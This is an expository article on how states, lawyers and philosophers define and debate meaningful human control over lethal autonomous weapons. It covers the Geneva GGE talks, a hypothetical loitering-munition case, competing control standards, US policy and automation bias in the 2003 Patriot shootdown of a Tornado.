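# Human control and responsibility in the governance of lethal autonomous weapons

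## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon is a system that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator intervening. Some are already in service. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, with repeated demands that people keep control over the use of force and that someone can be held responsible when it goes wrong. Whether either demand makes sense depends on what the weapon does and what people decide before it is activated.

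### Definition by function

Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked for two and a half years on successive drafts of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), applies to any combination of weapons and other technology that works as one system and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in any of these tasks. Engaging a target means attacking it. The definition does not depend on the weapon's shape or type of software, and as the Turkish outlet A News correctly notes, some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

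People write a target profile for every autonomous weapon. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, defines this as the "set of conditions under which such a system will apply force". One condition can be a radar signal of a known type, or a hot engine inside a certain outline. The weapon attacks when its sensor readings fit the profile closely enough.

Delegations disagreed over what it means for a weapon to "identify" a target. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reported from the September 2025 session that some took it to mean recognising an object that fits the target profile, while others took it to mean creating the profile. Hardly any weapon would meet the definition on the second reading, because hardly any can create its own profile. The group had dropped the word in May 2025. The December draft restored it, but specified that a weapon stays within the definition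 even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. A weapon also stays within the definition when it is used to destroy equipment and nobody dies. That clause was included in return for keeping "lethal" in the name, which the United States, Russia, China and others wanted and many smaller states thought had no basis in law.

A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator makes the decisions about targets and force, even though it can look the same from the ground and do the same damage as an autonomous weapon. Decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets to people who then decide, are not autonomous weapons either. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn (2025) warned that such tools may greatly increase civilian deaths, and that a focus on autonomous weapons could lead regulators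 to overlook them.

Mines are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. Nobody chooses a mine's victim either, and a mine also goes off when a physical condition is met, such as weight on a plate. Under the draft's wording, the difference must lie in "identify" and "select". A pressure mine holds no description of a tank or a soldier to compare anything with, and it explodes under anything heavy enough. But a weight threshold is arguably a very crude profile, and a mine whose sensors could tell a tank from a truck would be hard to exclude from the definition. The drafters left room to exclude types of system later, and mines already have their own treaty rules.

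### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand sorts weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person acts, as with an armed drone whose remote crew chooses the target and fires. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can complete the whole sequence itself while a person watches and can step in. Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic gun against incoming missiles, works this way when a sailor supervises it.

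With a human *out of* the loop, the machine completes the sequence alone. The usual example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into its target). As the legal scholar Aurel Sari described it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), its users can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, dives at the radar if they match, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting.

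The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is not sharp, and writers place the same weapon on different sides of it. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) puts Phalanx out of the loop, with sentry guns and Israel's Iron Dome, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so much poorer than the machine's. It also concedes that the difference is one of degree. An off switch is little use to someone who cannot judge the situation before the gun fires. What the supervisor can see and how long she has to act are therefore more informative than the label.

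### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already covers autonomous weapons. It places duties on states and people, not on machines. Three of its rules are the most relevant to these weapons.

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter.
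- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, which include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.

The duty to verify targets comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Sari divides it into four tasks for the attacker: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. People can finish all four before launch if they have chosen the target in advance, but they cannot finish the last if the weapon chooses it. They can establish that mobile rocket launchers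 are lawful targets without yet knowing whether the object a sensor picks up an hour later will be a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

Lawyers disagree about what the law of war requires of people who use autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes respect for this law, holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. By Sari's account, this position requires users to be satisfied, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. In practice, that limits the weapon to narrow types of target, small areas and short missions. Sari thinks users cannot meet this requirement, because at activation there is no particular object to classify. He would let the weapon do part of the verifying if its users can anticipate how it will do so. Both sides accept that the weapon can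 hit an object without anyone having looked at that object first.

### The convention, the expert group and the consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 states parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Iran, North Korea and Syria are among the states that are not parties. The treaty is mostly a framework, with the bans and limits set out in protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Membership varies by protocol. For example, 117 states have accepted the one on incendiary weapons and 111 the one on lasers. Campaigners want a further protocol on autonomous weapons.

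The parties held informal expert meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the GGE. In practice it is a meeting of national delegations, not the panel of specialists its name suggests. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists it as open to every party and to international and non-governmental organisations. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant writing down what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected the results in the rolling text. The group adopted a final version on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, and in November the parties gave the group two more years without settling the legal form.

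The Geneva talks run by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus exists when no state formally objects, and that asking for a vote counts as an objection. This is a weaker condition than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can let it through and put its reservations on record. Turkey did this on 4 September when, according to the UN's automatic transcript, its delegate was ready to join consensus on the report but stated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

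A single state can block a text by objecting, however many others support it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states backed negotiations on binding rules by September 2026, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the Geneva talks did not decide by vote. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected in November to the word "negotiate" in the group's new mandate, and the others had to settle for "develop".

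Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) includes the charge that some states have been "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. Ebo and Prizeman, however, credit the rule with keeping militarily significant states in the talks, and a treaty that the main owners of a weapon refuse to join may restrain few of its users. States frustrated by a veto can also negotiate elsewhere. Like-minded governments wrote the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention after talks inside it had stalled. Because the GGE works by consensus, any text it agrees shows what no participating government was prepared to block, which may be much less than most of them wanted.

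### The tractor case

Suppose an army has sound intelligence that there are enemy tanks in an area of farmland. A commander orders an attack. An operator enters the area's boundaries, a two-hour limit and the target type "tank", then launches several loitering munitions. They circle while their software compares sensor readings with a stored profile. During the second hour, one dives on a civilian tractor and destroys it. No part has failed. The tractor's engine heat and its outline from above matched the profile closely enough to exceed the threshold for an attack. The operator could have recalled the munitions at any point, but they sent no picture before the dive, so she had no reason to.

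The weapon clearly falls within the Geneva definition, whether or not the driver got clear. Just before the group adopted its final text, In den Bosch put the group's understanding of the wording on record. If people name a category of targets, such as "tanks", and the system determines which objects in that category to attack, the system meets the definition. If the commander had instead picked out one particular tank formation, a clause in the September version might have excluded the same munitions. Ireland's delegate called that clause a loophole, according to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Her delegation reasoned that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it ranges, which is also true of the tractor.

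Harpy would be less likely to make this mistake, because a hostile air-defence signal is strong evidence of a military object, whereas heat and outline are only proxies for military status. Because the munition attacked the tractor itself, the error is one of distinction and verification. Proportionality would be the issue if the munition had hit a real tank and the blast had caught a tractor beside it.

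Six parties had a hand in the attack, and each knew something different.

| Party | Contribution | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Ordered the attack; chose the area and the two hours | That tanks were in the area, and that people farmed there | Which object the munitions would hit, or where and when |
| Operator | Entered the settings and launched | How to use the weapon, and the limits stated in her training | What lay beneath the munition when it dived |
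| Programmer | Built the profile and set the threshold | That tests had produced a few false matches | Where anyone would use the weapon |
| Weapons reviewer | Advised that the state could lawfully use it | The test results and the conditions of the tests | Whether the results would hold on this farmland |
| Procuring official | Bought it | The specification, and the reviewer's approval | The details behind that approval |
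| State | Fielded the weapon and bears duties under IHL | Whatever its officials had on file | Anything that none of them knew |

The December draft would have the state review such a weapon before deployment, test it, train its operators and keep it under a responsible chain of command. It also rules out holding the machine responsible, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", which leaves six candidates. The commander decided to attack, and the programmer, perhaps years earlier, decided what would count as a tank, but nobody decided to hit the tractor. This leaves the question of who controlled the attack and who is responsible for it.

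## What meaningful human control requires

People had some control over the attack that destroyed the tractor. The programmer wrote the profile, the commander chose the area and the operator launched the munitions. Campaigners demand more than some control. They want *meaningful* human control, and whether this attack met that standard depends on whose definition one accepts.

### Where the phrase came from

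The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. The British government had promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, its defence ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that finds and reports targets to one that fires based on data from its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be lawful if the aircraft's control system properly assessed the legal rules.

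The group Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some of a mission's parameters, so promising human control rules nothing out unless the promise comes with a standard. It therefore proposed minimum requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why any specific object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

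These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 thought that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, the surroundings and the effects.

Article 36's proposal avoided a dispute over how to define autonomy. The British ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand higher-level intent, so a ban using its definition would have covered no existing weapon. The Pentagon's definition, like the later Geneva one, was based on function, and a ban using it would have covered weapons to which hardly anyone objected, such as ship defences that navies had used for decades. Article 36 asked instead what people must do when they use force, which governments could discuss without first agreeing on where autonomy begins.

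*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with the term "meaningful human control" and reports that many states welcomed it at the first Geneva expert meeting, in May 2014. UNIDIR saw an advantage in the term because diplomats could use it without technical training and without guessing what machines would be able to do in twenty years. But UNIDIR also noticed that people had started to leave off the words "over individual attacks". Some now meant control over weapon systems, and others meant control over their critical functions, roughly the selecting and attacking of targets. These are different demands, since an army can have excellent control over a weapon system, in that the system is reliable and well maintained, but very little control over where a particular munition strikes.

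Some campaigners then built the phrase "meaningful human control" into their definition of the weapons they opposed. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. By this definition, nobody could have meaningful control over such a weapon, and the old dispute returns as one about the word "meaningful". The Geneva definition avoids this problem because it covers the munitions in the tractor case whether or not anyone had meaningful control over them.

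### An informed decision

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from what armed forces already do. Both were analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Horowitz later became a Pentagon official. They reasoned that a definition of meaningful human control that outlaws weapons armies use without controversy does not identify what is new about autonomy.

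In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons, asked for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have attacked without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after releasing it from a sling.

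Horowitz and Scharre arrived at their own standard by comparing cases. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and everything she knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. At least 30 countries defend against incoming missiles and rockets with systems that people switch on and supervise without approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre counted both cases as controlled, and contrasted them with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or making any judgement about it. The pilot does make a judgement, because she combines what the screen shows with what she knows about the missile, the possible targets and the situation.

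From this contrast they drew three components of meaningful human control:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
- operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context;
- designers, testers and trainers have done their work well enough for operators to control the weapon effectively.

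When a person makes an informed decision to attack, someone can answer for the attack and the moral judgement stays with a person. A weapon that is lawful when it works may still do great harm when it malfunctions, for instance by attacking a long series of wrong targets. Design, testing and training address this separate risk.

On this account, no one person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a fixed target relies on the planners and lawyers who approved it, and each of them is responsible for his or her own part. Horowitz and Scharre added that relying on others does not mean trusting them blindly, but they did not say how a pilot, or the operator in the tractor case, would know that her reliance had become blind trust.

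Horowitz and Scharre also left open the legal status of meaningful human control. It may be only a way of designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing law. Or it may be an additional rule, in which case a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal for lack of human control. Their test of whether operators have enough information to act lawfully fits the first reading much better. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much an attacker must verify before launch, so they will also disagree about how much information is enough.

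### Control attack by attack

A commander who sets the rules of engagement for a whole operation makes an informed, conscious decision about force. Horowitz and Scharre did not settle whether that is enough for meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva delegates, Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes argued that it is not.

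The two authors began with control over technology in general, which they treated as a matter of degree. People have more control when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that a user can find out what it is doing and why. They also have more control when they have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. A person must start the process while that information is still current, and it must be possible to intervene in time. Identifiable people must also face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

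Some of this control comes from engineers and buyers before a war, and some from courts and disciplinary bodies after it. But Roff and Moyes thought that neither could replace a commander's judgement about each attack. They based this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which puts the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They inferred that the drafters wanted people to apply their own judgement to each attack at the tactical level, where soldiers carry out particular engagements. On this reading, a general's order for a campaign cannot replace that judgement, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person has ordered it to.

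Much therefore depends on what counts as one attack, and the law sets no clear limits on an attack's area or duration. A commander could describe a day's hunting across a whole province as a single attack, apply her judgement once and formally comply. Roff and Moyes saw this danger and hoped that a requirement of human control would counteract it. The requirement seems unlikely to do so alone, because it applies to each attack and so needs a separate limit on how large an attack can be. They did offer a reason for keeping attacks small, which is that a commander is less able to predict what a weapon will do the longer it operates and the wider the area it covers.

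### Control that varies with the weapon

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini try to set limits suited to different weapons and uses. They start from three roles that they think people must always keep. The first is to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or excessive civilian harm. The second is to secure accountability, by ensuring that someone can be held criminally responsible for an unlawful attack. The third is to be the moral agent behind any decision that affects the life, body or property of people in a war, because a machine is not a moral agent.

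Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that any single procedure secures meaningful human control over every weapon. If a person had to choose every target, Phalanx and Iron Dome could not shoot down missiles as they do now. If good planning before launch were always enough, a munition could loiter for hours over a place that civilians might enter. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

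| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in the choice of target | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises, and can abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the goals of the mission beforehand |

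Levels 1 and 2 are the default, but states could agree on exceptions by writing if-then rules about a weapon's task, surroundings and abilities. For example, Level 4 might be acceptable if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in an orderly environment. Loitering, learning and swarming are all reasons for more control, because they make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. Level 5 is not enough unless the limits of space and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target. A salvo of missiles against one specified line of tanks would meet this condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

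A weapons reviewer could apply this scheme more easily than the general standards of Horowitz and Scharre or of Roff and Moyes, because it would specify which level applies to the weapon under review. The exceptions would be difficult to agree on. If they required consensus, as decisions in Geneva do, a single government could block an exception and hold every other government to the default.

### Tracking and tracing

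A list of duties doesn't explain why performing them amounts to control, or why that kind of control makes someone responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, tried to explain both in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starting from the philosophy of free will.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had published a theory of responsibility in 1998. It belongs to a family of theories called compatibilist, on which people can be responsible for their acts even if those acts have a complete causal explanation. What matters is how the act comes about. Fischer and Ravizza require "guidance control", which has two conditions:

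- **Responsiveness to reasons.** The process in the person that leads to the act must be able to recognise strong reasons for acting otherwise, and to change what she does, across a fairly wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobe who stays indoors while someone in the street needs help can see the reason to go out, but his phobia stops him from acting on it.
- **Ownership.** The process must be the person's own. She has to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them, and she needs good grounds for seeing things this way. Someone who acts after brainwashing may respond to reasons perfectly well, but they are somebody else's reasons.

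Delegating a decision to a device does not in itself end anyone's responsibility for it. If someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin, knowing that the result is random, she can't blame the coin afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this the useful part of compatibilism.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about one person's mental processes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to the whole system through which people act, including the software, the sensors, the operator and the officers above her. They turned the two conditions into requirements on that system, which they called tracking and tracing.

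**Tracking** replaces responsiveness to reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have held it had the facts been different. Suppose a viewer sees Federer beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final, concludes that Federer is this year's champion, and switches off the television. Rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's too. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he did not know who had won, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

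For a munition that targets tanks, the test is whether the system would classify an object as a tank if it were one, and would not if it were something else. Both conditions must hold in a wide variety of circumstances, not only those in which the system has happened to work so far. One image classifier seemed to separate wolves from huskies very well, but it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who give this example, do not demand perfection and accept that users may need to set a threshold of reliability that is reasonable for the purpose.

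Tracking requires a system to get the facts right and to respond to the moral reasons relevant in the situation. If the presence of children is a reason to call off an attack, the system has to behave differently when children are present. The reasons may be those of the operator, designers, legislators or policy-makers. People who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a weapon meets it, because they disagree about whose reasons count.

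**Tracing** replaces ownership. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to a chain of people. At least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system has to satisfy both of these descriptions:

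- she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold those effects against her because of her role.

To satisfy the tracing condition, the same person must both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. In their example, the programmers know the weapon's limits well but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. The organisation as a whole has the necessary understanding, but nobody in it satisfies the condition. The result is a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to be responsible for the harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

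Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that nobody has to be present at the moment of attack. Roorda argues that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think he expects too much of procedures. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to weigh before releasing such a weapon: its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and how well the operators are trained. Requiring her to assess all this does not make her able to do it, so armies would have to change their training, and designers would have to build systems whose limits a user can find out.

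The account's definition does not quite fit its example of the programmers and commanders. The definition requires only that a person be *in a position to* understand her role, but the gap in the example arises from what these people actually believe and feel. If the commanders could have asked for the test results, they were arguably in a position to understand the weapon, and there would be no gap. Many real cases, including the tractor, depend on how strictly one reads "in a position to".

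### Five verdicts on the tractor

The accounts disagree about the tractor, and those that reach the same verdict do so on different grounds.

| Account | Meaningful human control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No | Nobody had information on why the munition picked that object |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Perhaps | Whether the commander and operator knew about the false matches |
| Roff and Moyes | Probably not | The area and the two hours made the effects hard to predict, and nobody could tell when to intervene |
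| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | An offensive, loitering weapon chose its own target over farmland |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Probably not | The profile tracked heat and outline, and no one person both knew the limits and accepted responsibility for them |

The commander made a conscious decision based on sound intelligence, and the operator knew how to use the weapon. For Horowitz and Scharre, whether they had meaningful control could depend on whether training had warned that farm machinery can match the target profile. With that warning, they would have had what they needed to judge whether to launch over farmland, and hitting the tractor would be an error with a weapon under control, like a shell that falls short. If only the programmer and the weapons reviewer knew about the false matches, the commander decided without a fact she needed.

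The same fact matters to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but with a stranger result. Suppose that the commander had read the test results, knew that the munitions might well hit tractors, and launched them anyway because she did not care. She now understands both the weapon and her own role, so tracing is satisfied. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a very similar commander, who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and they conclude that tracking is satisfied too, because the weapon responds to the bad reasons that she actually has. The callous attack is therefore under human control, although the careless one was not. They accept this result, since control in their sense makes an attack somebody's own, and such an attack can still be a crime.

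Amoroso and Tamburrini would reach the same verdict about the callous commander. In their view, one purpose of control is to stop a weapon's errors from harming civilians, and her knowledge does not protect the farmer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to prevent harm as well as identify a culprit, since a person who understands the weapon and expects to answer for it has a motive to be careful. But their conditions can be met even when the commander isn't careful. Tracking and tracing may therefore not be enough for people who want human control mainly to protect civilians.

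The verdicts also differ when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the munitions search for air-defence radars in an empty desert and hit one. Horowitz and Scharre would very probably find meaningful control, and so would Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven if the signal library is good and the commander knows its limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not, unless states had agreed on an exception for weapons of this kind.

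### Why a veto button does not settle it

The operator could recall the munitions, but she could not see what was below them, so this power did not help the farmer. None of these accounts treats such a veto as sufficient. Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells her to. An operator who refrains from recalling munitions only because no alarm has sounded has little more control than that person.

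Better information would satisfy some of these writers but not others. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision with a veto only for weapons that defend against objects, so a live video feed would not make the tractor munitions acceptable to them. They also point out that a supervisor cannot really use a veto when the machine attacks faster than she can follow. Experiments and accident reports would have to show whether people use a veto well when they have the time and the view they need.

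Not all the accounts require a veto. Horowitz and Scharre consider missiles that nobody can recall after launch to be under effective control, because trained operators understand how the missile will behave and where it should not be used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the controlling person to be far from the attack in both space and time. Roff and Moyes call for a capacity to intervene in time, but they allow another system or process to intervene. Of the proposals discussed here, ICRAC's most clearly requires a means of aborting the attack.

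The sling stone is a weaker precedent than Horowitz and Scharre suggest. A slinger chooses the target before releasing the stone, which lands within seconds. A loitering munition selects its target after launch, perhaps an hour or more later, and much can change on the ground in that time. Horowitz and Scharre's argument is therefore much stronger against requiring an abort function on every weapon than against requiring one on weapons that keep searching for targets after launch.

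### The American standard

The United States uses a different phrase. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive came out five months before Article 36's paper. The department reissued it in January 2023 and kept those words.

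The newer version, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), ties the formula to practical measures. Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions. The armed forces must establish training, doctrine and procedures for it. Those who authorise or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

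Much of this resembles Horowitz and Scharre's third component, and they cited the original directive's list of safeguards with approval. The difference from Article 36's standard is in the wording of the general rule. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding, on good information, to release a weapon that she cannot influence afterwards. "Control" suggests that her influence continues, which is why UNIDIR called "judgment" the more passive word. "Appropriate" is also more flexible than "meaningful". For a gun that must hit a missile within seconds, the appropriate level of judgement over each shot may be none, whereas "meaningful" implies a minimum. However, Horowitz and Scharre quote a later briefing in which Article 36 itself accepted "appropriate" and "human judgement" as other names for the same or a similar idea.

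The attack on the tractor might well comply with the directive, because the commander exercised judgement when she ordered it and the state had tested and reviewed the weapon. It would still be open to question whether those tests were realistic enough for farmland. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition that human judgement has value, but complained that the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to resolve the ambiguity in the 2012 text.

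*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates a change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements may be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

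The directive was also due for revision. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the president had told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum from early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That would put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether a new directive followed, or whether one would keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment".

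### Too vague to regulate by?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" might be no more than a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, it would turn an argument about autonomy into one about the word "meaningful". At worst, governments would write it into an agreement, believe they had solved the problem, and make bad policy as a result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven objected that engineers cannot design to the phrase, and legislators cannot derive rules from it, without knowing what it means.

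UNIDIR answered that a precise definition may not be needed. The law of war already contains terms that its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", and states have managed without definitions. Roff and Moyes went further and argued that the word "meaningful" is meant to be open, so that negotiators have to work out how much predictability, information or accountability is sufficient. In their view this is a political choice, and governments with different interests will want to draw the line in different places. A phrase that settled the matter in advance would have lost the support of many governments at the start.

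This is a good defence of the phrase as a way to begin talks, but a weaker one of the phrase as law. "Unnecessary suffering" draws on a long history of argument over particular weapons, and a commander or court can apply it to an injury that has already happened. A rule on human control would also have to guide engineers, years before anyone knows where the weapon will be used. Armies that may fight together already work from different texts. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

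Despite the vagueness, everyone discussed here would deny that a person who presses a button when a light comes on has meaningful control, and everyone wants somebody to understand the weapon before using it. But if two governments signed a treaty on meaningful human control, one with Horowitz and Scharre's standard in mind and the other with Amoroso and Tamburrini's, the first could keep using loitering munitions that the second believed they had both given up. To prevent that, negotiators would have to specify at least what people must control, whether the weapon may choose targets after launch, and for how long and over how large an area it may search. The Geneva drafts use another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with Article 36's "control" and makes the required amount of each depend on the context.

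## Whether human control works in practice

Definitions of meaningful human control assume that a person with enough information and time will form an independent judgement. Critics doubt this because they think people who work with automated systems tend to accept the systems' output, so an army can put a person in the loop and gain little control over its attacks. The evidence comes mostly from air defence and decision-support software, and very little of it concerns people supervising munitions that search for targets on their own.

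### Schwarz's argument

The political theorist Elke Schwarz made the critics' case in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an ICRC blog post for the week of the GGE's third meeting. The post does not state the ICRC's own position. Schwarz argues that technology also shapes the purposes people use it for. Smartphones, for example, have changed what their owners pay attention to and expect, in a way that landline telephones did not. She thinks weapons that rely on AI change their users too, and she sees three obstacles to human control of these weapons.

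The first obstacle is cognitive. People reason deliberately about important or unfamiliar matters and automatically about routine ones. When they reason automatically, they think quickly, but they overlook doubts and gaps in the evidence and fit fragments of information into a familiar story. Schwarz, drawing on Sharkey, thinks that people rely mainly on automatic reasoning when they use computers, especially when the system is fast. The result is **automation bias**, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies.

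The second problem is epistemic, because software can only process what someone has turned into data. It can learn to label a chair or a cat quite reliably, but enmity is much harder to label because it is a relation between people. To challenge the software's assessment, a user would have to understand the data and reasoning behind it, and even the engineers may be unable to follow that reasoning.

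A third difficulty is the lack of time. Militaries want autonomous weapons largely because they are fast, and a ship defence system such as Phalanx detects, evaluates and responds to threats within seconds. Schwarz adds that software that predicts events and recommends actions creates a sense of urgency, which leads people to act on its output in good faith.

She concludes that moral agency "inevitably atrophies" as war comes to depend on such systems. A treaty could still require meaningful human control, but a person could meet that requirement without making a moral decision.

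These obstacles do not apply equally to every weapon. Lack of time is a serious problem in missile defence, but much less of one for a munition that circles over farmland for two hours. Schwarz also concedes that training and experience could overcome the cognitive obstacle, though she doubts that users can form an adequate mental picture of how an AI system works. Her claim about atrophy is the hardest to test because it describes a change over years. A test would have to follow the same people as they worked with these systems, whereas the experiments on automation bias last a few minutes.

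### The Patriot shootdowns

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The radar of an American Patriot missile battery displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

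The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They followed their rules of engagement. The board of inquiry found a long list of contributory factors, most of them outside the crew's control:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
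- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method.
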